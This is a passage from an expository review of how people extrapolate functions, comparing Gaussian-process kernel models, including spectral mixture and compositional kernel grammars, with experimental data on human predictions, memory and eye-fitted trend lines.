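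The second experiment used smooth curves from a squared-exponential kernel. The 52 remaining participants chose between the most probable continuation and a random draw from the same distribution. They chose the random draw 75 percent of the time, and a majority preferred it for 47 of the 50 curves. The GP model can never give the random draw more than a 50 percent chance of being chosen, because the other option always has a higher density. It fit the choices about as well as guessing, with an average log-likelihood of −0.692 per choice, compared with −0.693 for a coin flip. The maximum-entropy model fit better, with an average of −0.450.

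Segert and Cohen discuss the possible reply that people use a different kernel from the one that generated the curves. They answer that this kernel would have to favor much rougher functions than any kernel researchers had proposed for people. They also allow that some approximation to the GP calculation might explain the results.

A more serious problem is that the two models differ in their choice rules as well as their priors. An autoregressive process with normal noise is a type of Gaussian process. If the maximum-entropy model also chose the continuation with the highest density, it would favor curves with no noise and lose its preference for typical ones. A GP model that chose continuations resembling typical draws from its prior should show both effects. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the rule "choose the most probable curve", which earlier GP studies had also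 used for multiple-choice tasks, but weaker evidence against GP priors.

The maximum-entropy model also has a narrower scope. It needs evenly spaced inputs, and Segert and Cohen say it is not clear how to apply it to interpolation. They did not test it on learning difficulty, knowledge partitioning or iterated learning.

### Who chooses the kernels

Lucas and colleagues chose the four types of function and their weights based on earlier experiments with people. They did not tune the weights to improve the model's scores, but the experiments were only a rough guide. The ratio of rising to falling lines came from the chains, which can exaggerate a preference. For the other types, they knew only the order of difficulty, and 0.1 and 0.01 are round numbers that fit that order.

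Ideally, a rational model takes its prior from how common each kind of function is in the world. Lucas and colleagues admit they cannot show that their model does this, since nobody can count the functions that people encounter over a lifetime. They point out that many everyday physical relationships are close to linear, and that people say linear relationships are the most common.

The results are sensitive to the model's settings. For the arch, the GP with all four types had a correlation of .877 with people's extrapolations in the 2008 version, but only .513 in the 2015 version. The share of the prior on quadratics fell from 9 percent to about 1 percent between the two. The noise setting probably mattered too. Lucas and colleagues chose a noise variance of 0.05 for this model, a standard deviation of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained part of the arch covers only about 0.13 of the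 students' response scale, so the model could treat it as a noisy flat line.

Villagrá and colleagues tested the 2015 weights on new data from 322 people, with a periodic kernel added. The weights worked well for a line. For a quadratic whose visible part was nearly straight, the model extrapolated a straight line even with all 40 training points, while people who could see those points extrapolated an upward curve. The prior seems to have favored lines too strongly for these participants, or at least for this task. In 2015, Wilson and colleagues had instead tried inferring the kernel from people's own extrapolations.

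## Inferring a kernel from people's extrapolations (2015)

Lucas and colleagues chose their kernels first and then compared the model's predictions with people's answers. Wilson and colleagues instead searched for the kernel that made people's extrapolations most probable, so they didn't have to guess in advance which functions people expect. However, their method assumes that people extrapolate like a Gaussian process, and more than one kernel can often explain the same answers.

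### From continuations to a kernel

Statisticians usually choose a kernel's settings, such as the length scale, to maximize the marginal likelihood of the observed outputs. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define this as the probability of producing the data after drawing the model's parameters *w* at random from the prior:

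P(**t** | model) = ∫ P(**t** | *w*, model) P(*w* | model) d*w*

The name comes from averaging over the parameters, which statisticians call marginalizing. For a Gaussian process, the result is the joint normal density from the previous section.

A kernel chosen this way describes the source of the examples, which may differ from what a person expects. Wilson and colleagues therefore scored people's answers instead:

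1. *W* people see the same training points and continue the curve. The column **y**⁽ʲ⁾ holds the outputs that person *j* drew at the test inputs.
2. For trial settings θ of the kernel, the GP formulas give a mean **m** and a covariance matrix V for the whole continuation, given the training points.
3. The score of θ is the log probability of all the continuations:

   Σⱼ ln p(**y**⁽ʲ⁾ | **t**, θ) = −½ Σⱼ (**y**⁽ʲ⁾ − **m**)ᵀV⁻¹(**y**⁽ʲ⁾ − **m**) − (*W*/2) ln|V| + constant

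4. An optimizer adjusts θ until the score stops rising.

As in the previous section, the ln|V| term penalizes kernels that allow too many different curves.

The procedure treats each continuation as a random sample from a posterior that everyone shares. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgments resemble posterior samples in many perceptual and decision-making tasks. If people drew their best guess, those with the same kernel would all draw the same curve, and the responses would not show how uncertain they were. Segert and Cohen later found that people usually prefer a typical continuation to the most probable one. This gives the sampling assumption some support, although their participants chose curves rather than drawing them.

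### Why one curve is not enough

A kernel describes how outputs at different inputs vary together, which is hard to see in a single curve. Suppose that the outputs at two inputs each have a variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.9. If the mean is known to be zero, we can estimate the covariance from one curve by multiplying its two outputs. This estimate is 0.9 on average, but its standard deviation is 1.35, so the estimate from a single curve could easily be negative. Averaging the estimates from 20 curves reduces the standard deviation to 0.30.

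For *M* responses at the same inputs, the general estimate is

(1/*M*) Σⱼ **y**⁽ʲ⁾**y**⁽ʲ⁾ᵀ − **ȳ** **ȳ**ᵀ

where **ȳ** is their average. This requires no formula for the kernel, but it also needs individual responses. Earlier studies mostly fitted models to people's average answers, which no longer show how the outputs vary together.

Using a formula for the kernel reduces the uncertainty further, because many pairs of inputs then provide evidence about the same few parameters. If the kernel is stationary, the covariance depends only on the distance between two inputs, so all pairs the same distance apart help to estimate the same covariance.

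A reviewer of Wilson and colleagues' paper objected that learning a kernel from several draws was already standard in another kind of GP model. The researchers replied that they were doing it for a different purpose, to recover the kernel behind the predictions a learner makes from known examples.

### The spectral mixture kernel

The method also needs a kernel flexible enough to represent patterns that the modeler has not anticipated. For stationary patterns, Wilson and colleagues used the spectral mixture kernel, which Wilson and Adams (2013) had introduced in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*. For one input, with τ = *x* − *x*′, it is

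k(τ) = Σ_q *w*_q exp(−2π²τ²*v*_q) cos(2πτμ_q)

Each component has three settings:

- *w*_q is its share of the variance.
- μ_q is its frequency, so it repeats every 1/μ_q units.
- *v*_q controls how quickly the repetition fades. The fading follows a squared-exponential curve with length scale 1/(2π√*v*_q).

A component with frequency zero is an ordinary squared-exponential kernel. Suppose a component instead has a weight of 1, a period of 12 and a fading length scale of 24. Outputs half a period apart then have a covariance of −0.97, and outputs one, two and four periods apart have covariances of 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14. A GP with this kernel would continue a wave for several cycles before returning to its mean.

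The formula is based on Bochner's theorem, which implies that any stationary kernel is a combination of waves with nonnegative weights. The spectral density gives the weight of each frequency, and the spectral mixture kernel approximates this density with a few bell-shaped curves. With enough curves, the spectral mixture kernel can approximate any stationary kernel as closely as desired.

Wilson and Adams tested the kernel on monthly carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii. They fitted it to the first 200 months and predicted the next 301. The mean squared error was 9.5, compared with 980 to 1,200 for four standard kernels. In earlier work, statisticians saw the rising trend and the yearly cycle in these data and built a kernel for each. Wilson and Adams wanted the fitting procedure to find such patterns itself.

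### Recovering a known kernel

Wilson and colleagues first tried the method on simulated responses, for which they knew the right answer. They drew 20 data points from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. To simulate the participants, they used a second GP, with a two-component spectral mixture kernel, to produce random continuations from these points, each with 20 outputs. They then fitted a five-component kernel to the continuations, starting from random settings.

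The kernel fitted to one continuation captured the fast variation but missed the slow variation. Kernels fitted to 10 and then 20 continuations came closer to the kernel that had produced the continuations, rather than the one that had produced the data.

This is because samples, on average, receive their highest log probability from the distribution that produced them. A sufficiently flexible kernel fitted to enough continuations should therefore reproduce the correct distribution of answers at the tested inputs. But the simulation tested the fitting procedure only on respondents who met every assumption of the method: they shared one kernel, sampled from its posterior and drew without error. People may not meet these assumptions.

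### Learning from one function to the next

The human participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 20 of them extrapolated five functions in turn and then saw the first one again. All the functions came from the rational quadratic kernel:

k(τ) = (1 + τ²/2αℓ²)^(−α)

This kernel has heavy tails, so the correlation between outputs falls more slowly with the distance between their inputs than under a squared-exponential kernel. With α = ℓ = 1, outputs whose inputs are three units apart have a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the squared-exponential kernel.

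When people first saw the function, their continuations varied widely, and the kernel that Wilson and colleagues inferred already had a heavy tail. When people saw the same function again, their continuations were more alike, and the inferred kernel had nearly the right variance. Its tail was now heavier than the true kernel's, and they took this as a sign that people may have a strong prior expectation of long-range correlations. A squared-exponential kernel fitted only to the visible data could not represent the heavy tail and treated part of the pattern as noise.

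A second group of 10 people saw functions drawn from a more complicated kernel, a spectral mixture kernel multiplied by a linear one. As the experiment went on, they seemed to expect linear trends more, and their predictions became more similar. The correlations among their answers also resembled the true ones, but with only 10 people, the estimated correlation for a single pair of inputs is imprecise.

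Wilson and colleagues described participants as growing more confident, but a reviewer pointed out that nobody had asked participants how confident they were. The responses show only that people agreed more with one another. Repeating a function also doesn't isolate what people learned from the functions in between, because by then they had also practiced the task and seen that function before.

In *Learning to Learn Functions*, Li, Callaway and colleagues (2023) controlled for this by giving two groups different training functions and then the same test functions. In their first experiment, with 81 participants, the two sets of training functions had the same shapes, but one set was 50 units higher. The groups made different predictions from identical test data. People therefore carry expectations from one function to the next, at least about average height.

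### Sawteeth and steps

Standard kernels extrapolate functions with sharp corners and jumps poorly. To see how people extrapolate such functions, Wilson and colleagues showed 40 participants a sawtooth and a step function, with the order balanced across participants. These patterns are not stationary, so the researchers estimated the covariances directly from the responses instead of using the spectral mixture formula.

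The researchers first divided the responses into groups. For the sawtooth, a clustering algorithm found three groups, and people in one of them continued the teeth plausibly. For the step function, the researchers separated people who took between 50 and 200 seconds and whose curves varied by no more than 3 units from everyone else. The first group mostly drew steps, and the others drew rapid oscillations.

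Random curves drawn from each group's covariance matrix looked like that group's responses, including the teeth and the steps. GPs fitted only to the visible data did worse. With a spectral mixture kernel, the GP's continuation of the sawtooth soon returned to the mean. The same kernel captured some of the flat stretches and jumps of the step function, but its predictions were too confident. A squared-exponential kernel captured little of the steps' structure.

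This comparison favors the human kernels. A random curve drawn around a group's mean, using the covariance estimate above, has the same distribution as

**ȳ** + [*z*₁(**y**⁽¹⁾ − **ȳ**) + … + *z*_M(**y**⁽ᴹ⁾ − **ȳ**)] / √*M*

where the *z*'s are independent standard normal numbers. It is the average response plus a random mixture of the participants' own departures from it. Some resemblance to their drawings is therefore guaranteed. The GPs in the comparison had not seen any human responses.

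The matrix also describes how people's answers vary after they have seen one particular sawtooth, not how they would continue one with wider teeth. A stricter test would be to estimate the matrix from half the participants and use it to predict the other half's curves, or to estimate a kernel from one pattern and apply it to another.

### How smooth people think a function should be

The last experiment compared people's preferences with the marginal likelihood, which favors neither the smoothest nor the roughest explanation. Take two inputs one unit apart, with outputs of 1 and 0.5, and a squared-exponential kernel with a variance of 1 and no noise. The marginal likelihood depends on the length scale as follows:

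| Length scale | Correlation between the outputs | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.026 |

A short length scale allows almost any pair of outputs, so it gives each pair a low density. A long length scale requires the outputs to be nearly equal, which makes a difference of 0.5 improbable. This automatic penalty for unnecessary flexibility is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the penalty makes the next number after 9, 15, 21 millions of times more likely to be 27 than 149.5, even if the explanations that predict each number start with equal odds.

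In this experiment from the first section, people ranked seven curves through the same five points. The curves were the true function, the GP prediction with the greatest marginal likelihood, and five GP predictions with other length scales. Fifty people ranked the curves for each of four sets of points, which gave 200 rankings.

The smooth fit that people ranked first 37 percent of the time had the greatest marginal likelihood. People ranked each of the two smoother curves first about as often as the true function, and the three rougher curves first at most 18 percent of the time combined. One of the smoother curves had the lowest marginal likelihood of all seven, so people penalized smoothness less than the marginal likelihood did.

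But the curves were unevenly spaced around the best one. According to the figures that Wilson and colleagues published, the smoother curves differed from it by 0.5 and 1.0 in log length scale, and the rougher ones by 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5. Only the pair at 1.0 above and below was equally far from the best value. If these are natural logarithms, the smoother curves had length scales 1.6 and 2.7 times the best value, while the roughest had about a twelfth of it. Some of the preference for smoothness may reflect how extreme the rough curves were.

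The marginal likelihood is also an imperfect standard for judging people. In simulations with a known length scale, Wilson and colleagues found that maximizing the marginal likelihood overestimated the length scale on average, especially with few data. Participants who preferred even smoother curves than those that maximized the marginal likelihood may therefore have had the same bias toward smoothness, but more strongly.

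Lotfi, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues later criticized the marginal likelihood more broadly. It measures how probable the data were under the prior, not how well the model will predict new data after learning from them. A vague prior can have a low marginal likelihood and still predict well, because a few examples may rule out its bad hypotheses. So someone who disagrees with the marginal likelihood's ranking has not necessarily made a mistake.

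### What an inferred kernel establishes

Different kernels can give identical predictions at every tested input. Suppose an experimenter tests people only at whole-number inputs. The kernels cos(2πτ/12) and cos(26πτ/12) have periods of 12 and about 0.92, but they give the same covariance between any two whole numbers. For inputs half a unit apart, their covariances are 0.97 and −0.97, so their predictions halfway between whole numbers have opposite signs. Wilson and Adams ran into this problem in the carbon dioxide data, where the fitted kernel represented the yearly cycle as 1.08 cycles per month instead of 0.08.

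Testing people at more closely spaced inputs removes this ambiguity, but at distances longer than any tested, the inferred kernel still depends on the formula the modeler chose.

**Pooling people.** Suppose that everyone has a squared-exponential kernel with a variance of 1, but half have a length scale of 1 and half have a length scale of 5. Pooling draws from these two priors gives the average of the two kernels:

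| Distance | Length scale 1 | Length scale 5 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

A squared-exponential kernel that matched the pooled value at distance 1 would fall to 0.12 at distance 3 and almost to zero at distance 6. The pooled kernel has a heavy tail even though nobody in the group has a heavy-tailed kernel. Wilson and Adams note that the rational quadratic kernel is a blend of squared-exponential kernels with different length scales. The heavy tails in the first experiment could therefore come at least partly from differences between participants. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that people have different biases, but say they were mainly interested in the shared ones. Repeated responses from the same person would help to show whether the heavy tails come from individual people's kernels or from pooling different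 people.

A GP also cannot represent a choice between two separate continuations. If half of a group continues a curve with a slope of 1 and the other half with a slope of −1, the slopes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the best-fitting GP gives the slope a normal distribution with that mean and variance. In 38 percent of its continuations, the slope would then be between −0.5 and 0.5, although nobody drew such a slope. The same would happen with one person who alternated between the two rules. Sorting the responses into groups first, as Wilson and colleagues did for the sawtooth, can help if the groups are easy to see. The GP models with several relationships from the previous section can represent the two rules directly.

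An unsteady hand can make a person's kernel look rougher than it is. Suppose someone intends a curve with a variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, but misplaces each point by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between points 0.1 units apart then falls from 0.995 to 0.985. A modeler who attributed the whole change to the kernel would infer a length scale of 0.58 from that correlation. Adding a noise term to the model helps, but the modeler may then mistake intended variation for noise. If people drew the same continuation twice, the differences between the drawings would give a better estimate of the noise.

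The scoring may also favor rough kernels. When Akata and colleagues applied a similar analysis to language models, they checked it on predictions from GPs with known kernels. They found that a smooth GP's predictions for smooth functions were more probable under a rough kernel than under the smooth one. They attribute this to the rough kernel's broader predictions, which they call variance inflation. Their candidate kernels had a fixed output variance of 1, but the functions had been generated with a variance of 0.001, so none of the kernels matched the source exactly. The human experiments fitted the kernel's settings to the responses, which should reduce this problem, but this kind of check is useful whenever a study concludes that a learner expects rough functions.

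Even a well-estimated kernel might describe only one kind of task. A reviewer questioned whether there was a single human kernel, since the inferred kernels differed between experiments. The reviewer also suggested that participants might have been continuing shapes in pictures rather than learning functions. Wilson and colleagues replied that people adapt their kernels to the data, but that some properties, such as heavy tails, stayed fairly constant. They also proposed comparing graph tasks with sequential ones.

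### Fitting kernels to networks

Wilson and colleagues suggested that the method could also reveal properties of other learners, including deep neural networks. *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (Li, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) took a closely related approach, fitting a spectral mixture or Matérn kernel to predictions from many networks of the same design.

Studying networks avoids some of the problems of studying human participants. A researcher can train the same architecture 50 times from different random starting weights, test each network at any number of inputs, and record its outputs without the errors people make when drawing. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained 20 networks on sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Early in training, the fitted kernel contained only low frequencies, and higher ones appeared later. This agreed with earlier evidence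 that such networks learn slow variation before fast variation.

The fitted kernel could still miss important features of a network. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, produced functions with a sharp corner. The spectral mixture kernel captured the rise and fall on either side but could not produce the corner. This omission is serious for extrapolation because a smooth curve and one with a corner can continue very differently.

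The two methods also treat the training points differently, which affects any comparison of people with networks. Wilson and colleagues scored people's continuations given the training points, so the fitted kernel was meant to represent what people had added to the examples. Li and colleagues scored a trained network's predictions without conditioning on its training examples, so their kernel mixes the network's inductive bias with what it learned from the data, except when they fitted it to untrained networks. Neither study attempted a direct comparison, which would need the same training points, test inputs and scoring for both people and networks.

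## Complex functions built from simple parts (2016 to 2018)

The spectral mixture kernel can represent a wide variety of patterns, but it describes them with frequencies and weights, which few people would use to describe a curve. Someone looking at monthly airline passenger numbers is more likely to see a yearly wave on top of steady growth. In 2016, Schulz and colleagues proposed that people understand complicated functions by breaking them down into a few simple ones. They expressed this idea as a grammar of kernels and tested it against the spectral mixture kernel.

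### A grammar of kernels

A compositional kernel is one made by adding and multiplying simpler kernels. The grammar starts with three basic ones, where τ is the distance between the inputs *x* and *x*′:

- **Linear:** (*x* − *c*)(*x*′ − *c*), for straight lines that cross zero at *c*
- **Periodic:** *s*² exp(−2 sin²(πτ/*p*)/*r*²), for patterns that repeat exactly every *p* units, with *r* controlling how smooth each cycle is
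- **Smooth:** the squared-exponential kernel, for curves that change gradually

Adding or multiplying two valid kernels always gives another valid kernel. If a function is the sum of two independent functions, its covariance is the sum of their covariances. If it is the product of two independent functions *g* and *h* that both have a mean of zero, its covariance is the product of theirs, because

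E[*g*(*x*)*h*(*x*) *g*(*x*′)*h*(*x*′)] = E[*g*(*x*)*g*(*x*′)] × E[*h*(*x*)*h*(*x*′)]

Schulz and colleagues allowed at most three basic kernels in a structure, with each used no more than once per structure. This gives 14 structures: three single kernels, three sums of two, three products of two, and five that use all three. They based their grammar for combining kernels on one that Duvenaud and others developed in 2013 to find structure in data automatically.

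### Line plus wave and line times wave

Suppose a learner knows a pattern has a period of 4 and has seen three exact readings: 2 at input 1, −6 at input 3, and 10 at input 5.

If the structure is linear plus periodic, the wave contributes the same amount at inputs 1 and 5, so the whole rise from 2 to 10 comes from the line. Each cycle repeats the previous one, 8 units higher:

*f*(*x* + 4) = *f*(*x*) + 8

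If the structure is linear times periodic, the line sets the size of the wave instead. With a line that crosses zero at input 0, the swings grow in proportion to the input:

*f*(*x* + 4) = *f*(*x*) × (*x* + 4)/*x*

The table compares these predictions with those of the smooth kernel alone, with a length scale of 1.

| Input | Line plus wave | Line times wave | Smooth kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | −14 | 1.5 |
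| 9 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | −22 | 0 |
| 13 | 26 | 26 | 0 |

All three kernels fit the readings exactly. The sum and the product also predict the same later peaks, but the low points rise under the sum and fall further under the product.

To choose a structure, the model finds the best settings for each one and compares their marginal likelihoods. The product can fit these readings only because the second peak is exactly five times the first. The sum allows any second peak, so it gives this one a lower probability. With a noise variance of 1, the product makes the readings about 15 times as probable as the sum does. If the two structures were equally probable before the learner saw the data, the odds afterward are also about 15 to 1 in favor of the product. The comparison slightly favors structures with more settings, because it uses the best values instead of averaging over all plausible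 ones.

### Choosing and drawing continuations

The forced-choice experiments described in the first section fitted each kernel to 71 points on each curve, at inputs from 0 to 7, and used its average prediction to continue the curve to 10. The first experiment used 20 curves generated by the grammar. People chose the compositional continuation 69 percent of the time, the spectral mixture's 17 percent, and the smooth kernel's 14 percent. Because the grammar had generated the curves, people who simply recognized the most accurate continuation would also have favored the compositional one.

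The second experiment reversed this advantage by using 20 curves from a spectral mixture kernel. The 65 new participants still preferred the compositional continuation by about two to one, so accuracy is a much less likely explanation of their preference.

People might still prefer continuations that they would never produce themselves, so Schulz and colleagues asked 36 people to draw curves through 50 clouds of dots. Each cloud had one gap inside the data and another beyond it. The table gives the typical distance between people's drawings and each kernel's prediction, in the graph's units.

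| Kernel | Gap inside the data | Region beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 58 | 84 |
| Smooth | 56 | 98 |
| Spectral mixture | 87 | 110 |

The smooth kernel did as well as the compositional one within the range of the data, but outside that range the compositional kernel was about 14 percent closer to people's drawings. This advantage is modest, even though the grammar had generated all the curves.

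### Sampling expectations through repeated choices

Schulz and colleagues next used people's choices to estimate how probable they found each of the 14 structures. On each trial, a participant chose between the continuation they had most recently accepted and a new one from a randomly selected structure. The method assumes that someone who gives structures *a* and *b* probabilities P(*a*) and P(*b*) picks *b* over *a* with probability P(*b*)/(P(*a*) + P(*b*)).

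If a participant currently holds each structure with its own probability, the chance of moving from *a* to *b* on the next trial is

P(*a*) × 1/14 × P(*b*)/(P(*a*) + P(*b*))

This expression stays the same if we swap *a* and *b*, so moves from *a* to *b* are as frequent as moves from *b* to *a*. Over many trials, the participant will therefore hold each structure in proportion to its probability. As with the chains of learners, this result depends on how people choose. Someone who always picked the more probable option would end up with a single structure, and the method would exaggerate their preference for it.

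In the first of these experiments, 51 people made 30 choices for each of eight curves generated by the grammar. How often people held each structure over the last five trials correlated at 0.91 with a measure based on how well that structure explained the curve.

Another 51 people did the same task with four real series: airline passengers, carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii, searches for the band Wham!, and gym memberships. The participants did not know what the numbers represented. Real cycles rarely repeat exactly, so the researchers multiplied the periodic kernel by a smooth one to let the waves change gradually. The correlation was 0.83. For the airline and carbon dioxide data, people settled on structures like those statisticians had found before.

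These experiments show that people can pick out a suitable structure within the grammar, but not that they prefer the grammar to something else, because every option came from it. The eight generated curves were also not very varied, since four were a line plus a wave and seven included a linear part. Thirty trials is also a short run. With 14 structures, a particular one has about an 11 percent chance of never appearing as a new option.

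### Predictability, memory and perceived number

If people represent functions with simple parts, functions made from those parts should also seem more predictable and be easier to remember. Before testing this, the researchers needed to know what makes a function seem predictable.

In 2015, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions*, approached the question with learning curves, which give a model's expected error after *n* examples. For the Matérn kernels they used, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to

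(σ²/*n*)^((2*s* − 1)/2*s*)

where σ² is the noise variance and *s* is the kernel's order of smoothness. With ten times as many examples, the error falls by a factor of 3.2 when *s* = 1, 5.6 when *s* = 2 and 6.8 when *s* = 3. Smooth functions benefit more because each example gives information about a wider range of inputs.

The researchers asked 47 people to rate how well they could predict 50 functions from scatter plots. Ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with smoothness and −0.24 with noise, while the number of points made almost no difference (0.06). People therefore tended to rate smooth but noisy functions as easier to predict than rough ones with little noise. The greater influence of smoothness depends partly on the values the experimenters chose, since a wider range of noise levels would have given noise more influence. The theoretical error had a correlation of −0.34 with the ratings,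 so it predicted them no better than smoothness alone.

The 2016 experiment compared 20 compositional functions from the grammar with 20 functions from spectral mixture kernels. Fifty people saw 50 to 100 points from a function and rated how well they could predict its output at a new input. They rated the compositional functions as more predictable, whether they judged functions one at a time or in pairs. The difference grew as they saw more points, as we would expect if people need enough data to recognize the parts.

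In 2017, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *Compositional Inductive Biases in Function Learning*, extended the comparison to tasks that involve no prediction. Schulz describes three of them in his thesis summary:

- **Memory.** People saw several functions in a row and then judged whether a further one had been among them. They remembered compositional functions better.
- **Change detection.** The researchers swapped some of a function's points, and people noticed the change more easily if the function was compositional.
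- **Perceived number.** People estimated how many dots lay along a curve, and underestimated more when the curve was compositional. The suggested reason is that people see dots in a clear structure as parts of one whole.

*Communicating Compositional Patterns* (Schulz, Quiroga and Gershman, 2020) later tested how well people could describe the same curves in words. In the experiment, 31 people each saw six curves for ten seconds and described them from memory. Another 49 people then redrew the curves using only the descriptions from the seven best describers. Their drawings of compositional curves were more accurate than their drawings of the other curves, and 104 judges gave them higher average ratings (39.6 out of 100, compared with 33.3). People described compositional curves with words such as "mountain", "valley" and "repeat", but for the other curves they more often gave drawing instructions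 with words such as "starts", "top" and "bottom".

### Whether the comparison was fair

Because the results could depend on which curves they chose, the researchers generated many curves from the grammar and from spectral mixture kernels with two to six components, then selected 20 from each source that were similar on two measures. The first, spectral entropy, measures how evenly a curve's variation is spread over frequencies. The second, wavelet distance, compares the shapes of curves while allowing for shifts and differences in scale.

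This matching makes it less likely that people remembered compositional curves better just because those curves were less complex overall. The compositional curves could still contain more steady trends and exact repetition. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since people should look for these features if the grammar is right. But the memory results then show only that such features are easy to remember, not that people combine them as the grammar does.

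A bigger problem is that the grammar's rival, the spectral mixture kernel, is a fair comparison only within the range of the data. Schulz and colleagues describe it as similarly expressive because it would make similar predictions to the grammar if both had unlimited data. But the spectral mixture kernel is stationary, so its predictions normally return to the mean at some distance from the examples, while a structure with an added linear kernel can continue a trend indefinitely. Ten of the grammar's 14 structures include a linear kernel, so people may have preferred compositional continuations because those continuations kept rising or falling. Adding a linear kernel to the spectral mixture would have tested this explanation.

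The drawing experiment suggests that some of the spectral mixture kernel's disadvantage may also come from poor fitting. Although it includes the smooth kernel as a special case, its predictions inside the range of the data were much further from people's drawings than the smooth kernel's were (87 against 56). It has more settings to fit, and these can end up at poor values or fit the noise.

A learner who knew the 14 structures as whole patterns would make the same choices as one who built them with the grammar. Stronger evidence for composition would come from teaching people the parts and testing them on a combination they had not seen. Later studies did this with both people and networks.

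### Why people extend lines in one task and waves in another

People seem to expect rising lines in sequential tasks and find waves very hard to learn, but in graph tasks they readily continue waves and more complicated patterns. They may bring different expectations to the two formats, or they may bring the same expectations to both but remember too few examples in a sequential task to overcome them. Villagrá and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

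Each of their 322 participants learned one of three functions:

- A line, 0.7*x* + 0.2
- A quadratic, 0.7*x*² + 0.18
- A wave, −0.3 cos(5π*x*) + 0.5

Each participant also used one of three formats, which made nine conditions. In the bar format, the width of one bar showed the input, and participants set the height of another. In the two scatter-plot formats, they clicked a point on a vertical line above the input. The first plot kept all the points on the screen, while the second removed each point as soon as the participant submitted it. The second plot therefore looked like a graph task but made people rely on memory, as the bars did.

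Everyone learned 40 examples in order of increasing input and had to correct each answer until it was within 0.05 of the true output. They then made 40 predictions for larger inputs without feedback.

| Format | Average error outside the training range |
|---|---|
| Bars | 0.19 |
| Disappearing scatter plot | 0.19 |
| Lasting scatter plot | 0.10 |

In a statistical model that also accounted for the function, keeping the data in view reduced the error by an estimated 0.08 (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.13). Switching from bars to a scatter plot changed the error by less than 0.01, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.05, so the look of the display could still have some influence. The benefit of seeing the data did not differ detectably between the three functions.

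People's predictions for the line also fit the memory explanation. Those who had to rely on memory tended to extrapolate along *y* = *x* instead of the shallower line they had been taught. Earlier experiments suggest that people expect *y* = *x*. At an input of 1, it predicts 1.0 instead of 0.9.

The evidence was weaker for the researchers' specific claim that people who could not see the data remembered only the last five points. For the line, sorting people's predictions between the five-point and 40-point models identified the correct type of condition only 60 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

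The irregular waves that many people drew from memory were even harder to reconcile with that account. Villagrá and colleagues suggest that people may keep track of a function's general character better than its details. Someone could remember that the outputs go up and down but forget how far apart the peaks are. This would also explain how people in Said and Fischer's experiments recognized a curve's shape after typing poor predictions. Seeing the inputs in increasing order probably helped, since a shuffled order would make the rises and falls harder to notice.

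Other evidence suggests that people's richer expectations extend beyond graphs. Schulz reports that when people learned the two matched sets of functions one example at a time, they learned the compositional ones more easily. The compositional model also best described their predictions, both inside and outside the training range.

Most of the apparent conflict between the formats therefore seems to come from how much data people have available when they answer. When a network's answers differ from people's in a sequential experiment, the reason could just be that people forgot some of the data.

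### How people fit a trend by eye

People do not fit a line the way most statistical models do, even when they can see all the data. In four experiments in *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?* (Ciccione and Dehaene, 2021), people judged whether scatter plots were rising or falling, fitted lines to them, and extrapolated them. They could extract a trend from a plot that appeared for only a tenth of a second, but they overestimated how steep it was.

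The usual method, ordinary least squares, minimizes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Ciccione and Dehaene found that people's answers were closer to Deming regression, which here minimizes the squared perpendicular distances. If *S*ₓₓ and *S*ᵧᵧ are the variances of the inputs and outputs, and *S*ₓᵧ is their covariance, the two slopes are

least squares: *S*ₓᵧ / *S*ₓₓ

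Deming: [*S*ᵧᵧ − *S*ₓₓ + √((*S*ᵧᵧ − *S*ₓₓ)² + 4*S*ₓᵧ²)] / 2*S*ₓᵧ

Suppose the true slope is 1, the inputs have a variance of 1, and the noise in the outputs has a variance of 0.5. Least squares gives a slope of 1, while Deming regression gives 1.28. Ten units from the center of the data, the two lines are 2.8 units apart. Without noise, they would be identical.

In his lecture *La perception des graphiques*, Dehaene (2025) connects this bias to how people see objects. The line that minimizes perpendicular distances is also an object's principal axis, so people may find the trend in a cloud of dots by treating it as a single elongated shape. He adds that the bias also appears when people extrapolate by placing a dot. *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era* found the same bias when people drew lines through points, and it was strongest when the points were widely scattered, as the formulas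 predict.

If this explanation is right, people's extrapolations should depend on the graph's aspect ratio. Doubling the height of the example's vertical axis raises the Deming slope from 1.28 to 1.43 in the original units, while the least-squares slope stays at 1. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel models all the noise as error in the outputs, so its slope also stays close to the least-squares slope. It would therefore tend to extend a noisy trend less steeply than people do.

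The size of the bias in practice is uncertain. In their later work on exponential growth, Ciccione and colleagues found little bias when people extended straight lines, so the bias must be small for at least some graphs. As with least squares, a few extreme points can pull people's trend lines away from the other points. Ciccione (2022) found that this happened even when people were told to find and ignore the outliers.

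## How scenario and experience change extrapolation (1995 to 2023)

The students who learned about "Substance X" did not know what it was. If the experimenter had called it a sedative, they would probably have expected arousal to fall as the dose rose. Such names change what people predict, and so do the functions they saw earlier in the experiment. Two people can therefore continue the same points differently without either making a mistake.

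### Labels that agree or disagree with the data

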